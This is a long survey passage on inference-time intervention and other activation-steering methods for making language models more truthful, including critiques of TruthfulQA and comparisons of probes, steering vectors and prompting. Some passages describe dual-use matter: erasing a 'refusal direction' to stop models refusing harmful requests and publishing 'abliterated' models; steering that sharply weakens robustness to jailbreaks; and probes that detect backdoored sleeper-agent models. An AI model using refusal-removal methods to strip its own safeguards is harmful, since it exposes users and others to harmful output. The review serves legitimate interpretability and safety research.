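The truthfulness and informativeness scores come from two versions of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues, who created TruthfulQA, had trained to imitate human ratings. They found that the truthfulness model agreed with people on 90–96% of answers. Li and colleagues print many of the answers from their own experiment, and the model clearly misjudged some of them.

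Random errors of this size would not cast doubt on a gain of 30 points, but systematic errors might. ITI changes the style of the answers as well as their content, and the judge was trained on answers from older models. If the judge tended to rate cautious wording as truthful, answers produced with ITI would score well for sounding cautious. Ratings by people who didn't know which answers came from the altered model would have settled this, but the main results rely on the judge.

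The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper reports different figures. An appendix gives 54.5% as the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-7B with ITI, while the comparison of directions gives 45.1% for the same kind of vector. Nobody can now rerun the original scoring, because OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 model it used in early 2024. Researchers have since switched to other judges, including ones built on LLaMA-2, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

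### TruthfulQA as a measure of truthfulness

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for zero-shot tests, in which a model gets no examples from the benchmark. But ITI uses TruthfulQA to find its directions, choose its heads and set its strength. Testing on different questions keeps the model from being given the answers, but most of the questions still share some features. In particular, because the questions target misconceptions, the true answer is often a denial.

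Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how much of the difference between true and false answers lies in such features. They used the revised version of the benchmark, which pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions. Their classifier saw only six properties of an answer:

- the number of negations
- whether it opens with a negation
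- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the words

It was right 68.9% of the time without using the question or the answer's meaning, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the number of negations lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, a larger drop than leaving out any other property caused.

This matters for ITI because the probes and the difference in means come from the same collection of reference answers. If true answers contain more negations, part of θ will point from "no negation" to "negation", and part of the 83.3% accuracy may come from detecting style. Pushing along θ could then raise the score by making the model contradict the question more often, regardless of what it represents about the facts. Namjoo and colleagues also caution that a negative answer to a question about a myth is often the right one. Negation is therefore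 partly a cue to the label and partly something a truthful answer needs.

A stronger classifier does even better without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the revised benchmark, showing it only the two answers. It chose the true one 83% of the time on the other half. The probe on ITI's best head was also 83% accurate, but on a different task, judging one answer at a time. Some of the classifier's accuracy comes from factual knowledge rather than style, since a model can use facts about the world to choose between "Nothing happens if you smash a mirror" and "You will have seven years of bad luck".

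The flaw TurnTrout exposed in the original multiple-choice version is less relevant to ITI, because the options never appeared together in the model's prompt, even for the multiple-choice score.

Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* notes. Contamination is a much bigger problem for newer models than for the LLaMA models of early 2023. In 2024 Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA from its Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of open models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that some developers had included the benchmark in their fine-tuning data, so a high score might reflect memorised answers.

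TruthfulQA nevertheless remains a standard test. In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues described it as the "de facto benchmark" for whether models repeat common falsehoods, and it is still part of major evaluation toolkits. They also released a cleaned version with 476 pairs. To make it, they repeatedly removed the pair that most strengthened the stylistic difference, refitting their classifier each time, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding a limit. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.715 on the full set to 0.528 on the cleaned one. Recomputing ITI's directions from these pairs would be a simple way to test how much of its effect depends on style.

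### Does the model know more than it says?

Li and colleagues conclude from their results that a model may represent how likely a statement is to be true even while asserting a falsehood. They base this partly on the 40-point gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own.

The intervention gives some support to this view. The added vector is the same for every question, so when the altered model correctly states a fact that it previously got wrong, the fact must have come from the model. But a TruthfulQA answer can be true without containing much knowledge. A model that became more likely to deny whatever a question suggests would correct many misconceptions without representing which of them are false. The small gains on MMLU and Natural Questions are harder to explain this way.

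The 40-point gap is weak evidence, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Chandak and colleagues showed how large this difference can be, even without a probe, by giving the model Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with and without answer options. Agreement between choosing the right option and solving the problem without options was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the answer.

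The gap on TruthfulQA shrinks when the probe and the model do the same task. The logistic regression probe for Llama-2-7B-chat described earlier judged answers only 19 points more accurately than the model did when asked directly. Even then, the probe had an advantage over the model because it had trained on labelled answers from the benchmark and could have learned their style.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this kind of disagreement at MIT with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). For the model's own verdict, they compared the probabilities that it assigned to the two possible answers. The percentages correct were:

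| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, own verdict | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, own verdict | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probes always did better, but by less than five points on BoolQ and SciQ. On CREAK, the models' own answers were close to chance, which suggests the prompt didn't work. The researchers used only one prompt for each experiment and think a better one could change the CREAK results substantially.

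They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs so that the model, like the probe, had learned from labelled data. The fine-tuned model's answers then beat the original probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of a probe's advantage can therefore come from its labelled training data.

An average also doesn't show why a probe and a model disagree. If the model gives a wrong answer 95% probability and the probe gives the right one 55%, the probe is scored as correct even though 55% is close to even odds. The MIT researchers call it *confabulation* when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. They found that much of the probes' success came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

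They use *heterogeneity* for cases where the probe does better on some questions and the model does better on others. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and raised GPT-J's score on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. Including the model's output should not have helped if the activations simply held the truth and the output distorted it.

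The phrase "knows more than it says" fits the cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. The researchers label these cases "deception", in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything. These cases were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors.

GPT-J is a weak model by current standards, so the result might not carry over to later ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, October 2026) revisited the question with newer models and originally argued that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output uses. A later version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reversed that conclusion.

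The first version used 50 questions to compute the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, then chose the candidate answer whose activations lay farthest in the direction of this difference. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 48% to 80%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.7% to 80.4%.

The starting scores were low because the researchers used cloze scoring. They gave the model the question without the options, then calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each option, adjusted for length. This method can undervalue a correct answer with unusual wording. A more familiar test includes all the options in the prompt, labeled with letters, and checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability.

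The later version includes that test, which is why its conclusion changed. In 36 comparisons on tests of knowledge, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 but scored below the lettered output in all 36. The models could therefore express the knowledge when the question was in a suitable format. The comparison somewhat favors the lettered output, because the lettered format lets a model compare the options, while the direction scores each one separately.

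TruthfulQA was the exception, because the direction beat the lettered output there as well, although the lettered output caught up in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The advantage could come from hidden knowledge about misconceptions or from stylistic cues in the reference answers. In the first version, a direction from ARC-Challenge improved on cloze scoring by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in three small models, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved on it by 38 to 45. This suggests that the second direction detected something largely specific to the benchmark.

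Armstrong and colleagues also tried to use the ARC-Challenge direction to improve what a model writes. The model generated five answers to each trivia question, and the researchers used the direction to pick one. This gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer, even though at least one of the five answers was correct for 46.7% of the questions. The researchers blame the format, because they had computed the direction from short answers and the model wrote longer ones.

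Two other papers from late 2026 measured how much activations add to information available without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted errors from the output alone and then added the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the correct response depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, it rose by 0.004 or less, but the output-based predictor was already close to perfect there. The gains were statistically reliable in all four cases, so the hidden states did add information, though not much.

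*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an even simpler baseline, which used features of the question, such as its category, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Category alone is quite informative, since the models answered 62% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 20% in the hardest. Adding the hidden state raised prediction accuracy by 2.4 points overall but lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions, and both changes were within the variation between test splits. A probe that seems to detect errors may therefore be detecting hard questions.

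The same paper gives a reason to expect this. The model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its activations must contain that decision. But an answer's correctness also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent. Misconceptions may be a more favorable case than obscure facts, because a model's training text often includes both the myth and its correction.

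## Steering for truthfulness after ITI: improvements, comparisons and failures

ITI adds a fixed vector to each of a few attention heads, whatever the question. Later researchers have changed how they find the vectors, where they intervene, and whether they treat every input the same way. Several of their methods score well above ITI on TruthfulQA, but steering has worked much less well on other tasks.

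### Better directions

Li and colleagues had found signs that a single head separates true from false answers along more than one direction. In *Truth Forest* (2023), Zhongzhi Chen and colleagues trained several probes per head, with their directions at right angles to one another, and steered along all of them. They reported that Llama-2-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 40.8% to 74.5%. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), by Jakub Hoscilowicz and colleagues, chose heads using small neural networks instead of ITI's linear probes, and used activations from several tokens rather than one.

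Adding several directions at fixed strengths is the same as adding a single vector, their weighted sum. Such methods can therefore find a better vector, but they still add the same one for every question.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, worked out which fixed vector is best by one simple criterion. Take pairs of responses, one with the desired behavior and one without, and let *d* be the difference between their activations. The best vector *v* moves each undesired activation as close as possible, on average, to its desired partner. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

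E‖*d* − *v*‖² = E‖*d* − *d̄*‖² + ‖*d̄* − *v*‖²

The second part is zero when *v* equals the average difference *d̄*, which is the difference in means. The first part measures how much the difference varies from pair to pair, and no fixed vector can reduce it. For example, if half the pairs differ by (1, 2) and half by (−1, 2), the best vector is (0, 2), which is one unit away from each pair's difference.

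Im and Li also compared directions on seven behaviors, including refusal and wealth-seeking, by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at a single layer. On multiple-choice questions, the difference in means gave the desired answer the highest average probability for all seven. On a test of self-awareness, that probability was 65%, compared with 40% for a classifier's weights. In open-ended answers, the difference in means did best on four behaviors and the classifier's weights on three.

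Im and Li label the classifier's weights "ITI", which is misleading because ITI steers along the difference in means. The multiple-choice results therefore support ITI's choice of direction, although none of the seven behaviors is truthfulness.

### Whole layers and edited representations

Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). CAA also uses the difference in means but adds it to the residual stream at one layer. Each multiple-choice question in its training data appears twice, once ending with the letter of the desired answer and once with the other letter. CAA needs no probes to select heads, but a developer has to try different layers.

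*Spectral Editing of Activations* (SEA), by Yifu Qiu and colleagues (2024), removes part of the activation instead of adding to it. It uses labelled examples to find which directions vary together with activations for desired responses and which vary with those for undesired ones, then projects new activations to keep the first kind and discard the second.

SEA applies the same rule to every input, but the size of the change depends on the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first in the part SEA keeps and the second in the part it discards. SEA changes (3, 2) to (3, 0) but leaves (3, 0) alone, whereas adding a fixed vector would move both activations by the same amount.

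*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) trains a separate network to split activations into a part for meaning and a part for truthfulness, and edits only the truthfulness part. Zhang and colleagues reported an average gain of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models.

Stronger edits can damage other abilities. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares several methods on Gemma-2-2B, which scored 48.6 on TruthfulQA's true*informative measure and 51.9 on MMLU without steering. With ITI, the scores were 47.5 and 54.0, so it did not improve truthfulness. Activation Addition, a method related to CAA, raised the TruthfulQA score to 59.0 but cut MMLU to 35.3. The paper's own method, A-LQR, treats the model's layers as approximately linear and uses control theory to choose the edit. It raised the TruthfulQA score to 67.8, while MMLU fell only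 to 48.8.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve results on average while making many answers worse. Im and Li found that on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector is the average step from undesired to desired activations, so it may push activations that are already in the right place too far. A truthfulness vector could likewise worsen answers that were correct without it.

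Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this kind of harm occurs. They applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and attitudes. For about a third of the questions, steering lowered the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

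Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven prompt formats gave vectors with pairwise cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same datasets.

Steering worked better when the differences between desired and undesired training activations pointed in similar directions across examples, and when the two groups overlapped little along the steering vector. The agreement between these directions is closely related to the error that no fixed vector can remove in Im and Li's analysis. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the work on the same model and datasets. Braun concludes that a constant vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behavior.

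ITI probably faces the same difficulty, although truthfulness was not among the tested behaviors. ITI's best probe misclassified about one answer in six, so true and false answers overlap considerably even in the head that separates them best.

### Choosing a direction for each input

If the right push differs between inputs, a method could store several directions and choose among them as the model runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, did this for attention heads:

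1. They recorded each head's activations for true and false answers, as in ITI, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes.
2. In each selected head, they sorted the true activations into two to six clusters, and the false activations into the same number.
3. They paired each false cluster with a true one and drew an arrow from the center of the first to the center of the second. Six clusters allow 720 pairings, and they chose the one whose arrows pointed in the most similar directions.
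4. As the model generated text, they picked one arrow for each head's current activation and added it, scaled as in ITI.

They tried two rules for the last step. The "nearest-cluster" rule uses the arrow attached to the closest cluster center. The "min-perp" rule picks the arrow with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, so that steering changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

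Suppose a head has false clusters centered at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and true clusters centered at (1, 2) and (5, 2). Pairing each false cluster with the nearest true cluster gives the arrows (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. The crossed pairing gives (5, 2) and (−5, 2), with a cosine of −0.72, so IDEEA chooses the first pairing. If the clusters are equal in size, ITI's direction is (0, 2), which leaves each false cluster one unit from its paired true cluster. For a new activation at (1, 1), both of IDEEA's rules choose the arrow (1, 2).

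Wang and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on half of TruthfulQA's questions, having used the other half to find the directions. These are the true*informative scores, in percent, at each method's best settings:

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp | IDEEA, nearest-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 78.0 | 88.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
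| Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 27.6 | 57.2 | 52.9 |

The nearest-cluster version beat ITI in all six models. One of the two versions had the top score in four models, and SEA had it in the other two. ITI beat CAA in four models but scored far below it in Llama-2-7B, so neither attention heads nor whole layers are always the better place to steer.

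The researchers chose these settings using the same questions they report scores for. This favors IDEEA over ITI, because they tried 45 combinations of settings for each version of IDEEA and only nine for ITI. When they chose the settings on separate questions, the scores were similar, though ITI fell slightly below the unsteered Llama-3-8B. They also tested ITI only at strengths of 2 to 6, whereas Li and colleagues had settled on 15 for LLaMA-7B.

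The abstract reports an average gain of 9.9% over "the best input-independent baseline". This gain is relative, not in percentage points. The published scores give 9.9% only if SEA is excluded and the better version of IDEEA is used for each model. But Wang and colleagues classify SEA as input-independent, and including it reduces the gain to about 5%.

It is also unclear whether truth occupies separate clusters in these heads. The algorithm returns as many clusters as the researchers request, even if the activations form a single cloud. Plots of some heads show several peaks, however, and dropping the pairing step lowered the nearest-cluster scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Comparing against steering vectors picked at random from the same set would show how much of the gain comes from matching the vector to the input.

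ITI's effect on Gemma-2-2B also varied between papers. It raised the model's score by 18 points here but did not help in the comparison with A-LQR, where the unsteered model started about 20 points higher. Differences in prompts, judges or model versions could explain this, so scores from separate papers are a poor way to rank methods.

### Does a fixed direction cause refusals?

Wang and colleagues attribute some of ITI's failures to "refusal collapse". In their account, a model can be truthful in several ways, such as by asserting a fact, hedging or declining to answer. Steering along a single direction pushes the model towards whichever of these is easiest for it to produce, which for a chat model is often "I have no comment". Truthfulness then rises while the combined score falls.

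Their main example is Llama-2-7B, but its figures do not fit this account well:

| Method | Uninformative answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ITI | 45.1 | 30.6 |
| CAA | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| SEA | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | 19.8 | 14.4 |

They write that refusals "climb" to 31% under ITI, but the unsteered model refused more often than that. The share of other uninformative answers rose instead, from about 0.5% to 14.5%. CAA, which also uses a fixed direction, more than halved refusals. Fixed directions therefore don't always cause refusals, though IDEEA does reduce them.

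In the same results, the six models already gave truthful answers to 82–94% of the questions without steering, compared with 32% for the original LLaMA-7B. Min-perp steering improved Llama-2-7B mostly by getting it to answer more questions, rather than by correcting false answers. The share of informative answers rose from 63% to 85%, while truthfulness barely changed (93.7% before, 92.9% after).

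### Steering against sycophancy

Steering may work better on a more specific problem, such as a model giving up a correct answer when the user objects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged their answers with replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model gave in from those where it held firm, and steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from giving in.

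| | Gemma-3: correct answers abandoned (%) | Gemma-3: final accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2: correct answers abandoned (%) | Llama-3.2: final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Steering heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |

A model that never changed its answers would score low on the first measure, but both models still corrected some wrong first answers with steering. Judging from the figures, Gemma did so on about 18% of all questions, up from 11–12% without steering, while Llama's share stayed near 11–12%. Some of Llama's improvement may not be specific to the direction, because steering along a random direction also reduced abandoned answers by nine percentage points.

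Steering attention heads also worked better than steering the residual stream or the layers' other components, even though probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma. On MMLU, steering the heads lowered the rate of abandoned answers from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The written instruction had no effect on Gemma's MMLU rate but lowered Llama's slightly more than steering did.

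In Gemma, ITI's truthful direction made both the first and the second answers more accurate but did not change how often the model abandoned an answer. The truthful and sycophancy directions were only weakly related, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across heads. Similarly, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes for ordinary truth barely detect sycophantic lies. A developer who wanted both accurate answers and resistance to pressure would probably need to steer for each.

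### Side effects that standard tests miss

Researchers often check a steered model's fluency and general knowledge, as Li and colleagues partly did. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show that a model can pass these checks and still become less safe. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing them.

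In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the difference in means raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 92%. The share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%. But when the researchers added jailbreak text, meant to trick a model into complying, the share of safe responses fell from 55% to 27%. The three other models also became less robust to jailbreaks. In one of them, activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so steering towards compliance would affect both.

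Their second experiment is closer to truthfulness. They gave models a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and steered them to answer from the passage. This worked, and the models could still answer from memory when there was no passage. However, the steering increased the models' reliance on context without helping them judge which context to trust, so irrelevant or misleading passages also influenced them more.

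### Correctness on harder tasks

ITI's small gains on other multiple-choice benchmarks have not held up in a recent comparison. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used ITI as a baseline on seven benchmarks, with 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. In 21 comparisons, ITI never beat few-shot prompting by more than 0.02 percentage points. On the mathematics test Math-MC, Mistral's accuracy was 44.9% with few-shot prompting and 27.6% with ITI.

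These baseline figures need an independent check. In all three models, ITI's accuracy was 61.4% of the few-shot accuracy on Math-MC, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 96.2% on MMLU. Separate runs on three models would be very unlikely to agree this closely.

Unlike steering, CORAL reads activations without changing them. A small neural network estimates how far the model's probability for each answer option is from the ideal, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. CORAL then adds these estimates to the probabilities as corrections. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network predicts corrections of −0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, the second option ends up with the highest probability, 0.6.

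CORAL raised Mistral's accuracy from 61.4% to 74.9% on RACE, a reading test whose training questions it had used, and from 61.9% to 73.5% on ARC-Challenge, whose questions it had not used. The gain on Math-MC was less than one percentage point. CORAL shows that information about correctness can be useful even if pushing activations is not, but it only works when there is a list of answers to choose from.

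In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested more thoroughly whether a direction that reveals correctness can also produce it. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 instead, it can no longer reach the target without going back. The researchers can therefore label every step exactly, according to whether the target is still within reach.

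Linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered the model along the probes' weights, along differences in means, and along vectors they had trained specifically to make correct answers more likely. They varied the heads, layers, positions and strengths. In their main tests on attention heads, the best results on 256 problems were:

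- five answers corrected and four spoiled, with the difference in means
- five corrected and three spoiled, with the specially trained vector

Steering all 22 heads along the probes' weights corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. Steering more often mainly made more correct answers wrong. The vectors changed the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked, but they did not make it reason better.

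This model is tiny and handles only one kind of puzzle, so the result may not hold for large language models, though there is a plausible reason to expect that it would. When a model has learned a fact but tends to repeat a myth, adding a fixed vector could make it favor the fact. In ChainSearch, the right move depends on the numbers in each problem, so a fixed vector can't supply it. A high AUROC near the end may also reflect only whether the model has already found a solution.

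*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probe directions as steering vectors in seven language models, and its subtitle describes a "robust asymmetry" in this kind of probing.

### Prompting, fine-tuning or contrasting layers

A user who wants more truthful answers could also change the prompt, the weights or the way the model chooses tokens. *DoLa* (2023), by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft, changes how the model chooses tokens. It assumes that factual knowledge has more influence in later layers, so a token that gains probability between an earlier layer and the last one is more likely to be factual.

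At each step, DoLa converts the activations at several earlier layers into token probabilities and selects the layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It then scores each token by log(*p*_final / *p*_early). Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the final layer gives "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 4, so "Canberra" scores higher. DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, since otherwise an absurd token could score highest just because its probability rose from almost zero.

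Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised LLaMA models' scores on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points, similar to ITI's gain on LLaMA-7B. DoLa has the advantage of not needing labelled answers, which ITI uses to find a direction. But a popular myth may also gain probability in the later layers, and DoLa's contrast between layers would then favor it.

Prompting is the easiest alternative, and it often does as well or better. In Li and colleagues' own tests, putting a few example answers in the prompt improved LLaMA-7B more than ITI did. Wang and colleagues also steered Llama-3-8B to play a money-sharing game with a given motive, such as competitiveness. IDEEA produced an average gain of 292% over the unsteered model, slightly more than the 272% from a system prompt that only named the motive. A prompt that explained how a person with that motive decides produced a gain of 460%.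 The researchers treat this prompt as an upper bound because it describes what the test measures, but a real user could write it.

Steering can still help when the prompt is already good. In the IDEEA comparison, every prompt included six example questions and answers before the TruthfulQA question, so the nearest-cluster version's gains in all six models came on top of few-shot prompting.

The main argument for steering over fine-tuning is that it takes less computing time. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways of adapting models, cites evidence that steering can change sycophancy about as effectively as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues estimate that IDEEA needs five minutes on one graphics processor to collect activations from a 7-billion-parameter model, while fine-tuning takes 20 minutes for each combination of settings. In practice the saving is smaller than these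 figures suggest, because testing each combination takes about 30 minutes with either method. Joshi and colleagues' experiment showed that fine-tuning can also have large effects on TruthfulQA scores.

The case for steering is therefore strongest with open models, when a developer has a narrow target, such as sycophancy, or wants to adjust the strength of a behavior without storing a new set of weights. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Users of closed models can't change the activations, and Goyal and Daumé III consider prompting the most accessible and effective alternative for them.

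## Who built on the two papers, and what they took

Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed the ITI paper by Li and colleagues 15th in the March 2026 edition of its list of the most influential NeurIPS 2023 papers. The ranking shows that the paper is prominent, but researchers often cite a paper without using its methods, so it doesn't show how many people steer attention heads.

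Zou, Sun and colleagues cite both 2023 papers in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They list ITI as one of five examples of a standard way to edit activations, but they cite Marks and Tegmark for a calculation they use, which subtracts one group's average activation from another's. Outside comparisons of steering methods, researchers seem to have reused this calculation and the true/false statements more than ITI's full procedure.

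### Code and ready-made models

The code for ITI, honest_llama, had 539 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub when it was about two years old, according to the *honest_llama* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects. This was a modest following, which put it in the top 60% of projects on SourcePulse.

Kenneth Li also released *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B chat model with the intervention built in. Li explains in the model's notes that larger LLaMA-2 models would have needed a bigger graphics processor, but that the code to convert them is public. IBM has since added ITI to AISteer360, its toolkit for steering models, and published a guide to the method, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*. These releases make ITI easy to try, but they are not evidence that any company runs truth steering in a product.

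The code for the other paper takes more work to use. In *Geometry of Truth*, the guide to their repository, Marks and Tegmark tell users to first supply a copy of LLaMA and generate its activations for the datasets. The code also accepts models hosted on Hugging Face, and people can explore the data on an interactive website without running a model.

### Statements and probes as test material

The statements are easy to reuse because they are plain text that a researcher can run through any model. Poulis and colleagues used the statements about cities to study newer Llama and Gemma models. Sturgeon and colleagues tested role-playing models with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data.

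Walker and colleagues' paper on "centroids" is about finding features in any neural network, including ones that process images, and the truth datasets are just one of its tests. They argue that later layers may discard a difference that a linear probe can detect, which is the concern behind Marks and Tegmark's flip test.

To show this, they trained a network to recognize types of clothing in pictures they had artificially colored. In some versions of the data the color helped predict the type of clothing, and in others it was random. A linear probe on ordinary activations could read the color even when it was useless for the task, while a probe on centroids could read it only to the extent that it was useful.

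If centroids worked this way for truth, a probe alone might show which directions a model uses, with no need for a separate intervention. But the clothing experiment is only suggestive, because its network was small and the researchers controlled how useful the color was.

Work that reuses the statements also inherits their limits, such as the overlap between truth and popular belief.

### The difference in means for other concepts

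The best-known use of the difference in means for a concept other than truth is the "refusal direction", which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers compute it from prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that erasing this direction is very effective at stopping a model from refusing harmful requests. Developers have also removed the direction from models' weights, lightly fine-tuned the models to repair any damage, and put these "abliterated" versions online.

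Inference-Time Intervention used averages this way before Marks and Tegmark did, so they share the credit. The 2023 papers' more specific contribution was evidence that this simple vector can steer a model better than the weights of a trained classifier.

Zou and colleagues used the subtraction to study whether a model can report a change to its own activations. They showed a model ten labelled tokens and either added a vector for a concept to the activation at one of them or made no change. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing.

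They then looked at trials in which they had added a vector. They took the average final activation when the model named a position and subtracted the average when it answered "none". In the middle layers, the resulting direction separated the two kinds of answer on trials not used to compute it. The difference in means thus helped them find where the model determines whether to report a change, and they then identified attention heads that affect the report.

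If a model can detect an added vector, steering might change its answers partly because the model detects the intervention, as Zou and colleagues mention when discussing earlier work. Their experiment doesn't show that this happens with ITI. They chose the concepts, layers and strengths at which the models located the vector most accurately, and they asked the models about a change. When they made no change, Llama still named a position 37% of the time.

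### From truth probes to lie detectors

A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true, while a lie detector has to identify when a model outputs a statement that it represents as false. Lie detection is more useful for monitoring AI systems but harder to test, because researchers need to know what the model represents as well as what is true.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports an early success on a related problem, detecting "sleeper agents". These were models that researchers had trained to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code or insulting the user, when a prompt contained a trigger. Anthropic built the probes from generic pairs of exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

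Anthropic's explanation is that the activations of these models strongly and linearly represent whether a prompt will trigger the bad behavior. Researchers trained the models to switch between two behaviors, which may have created an unusually clear signal for the switch. Anthropic left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have as clear a signal.

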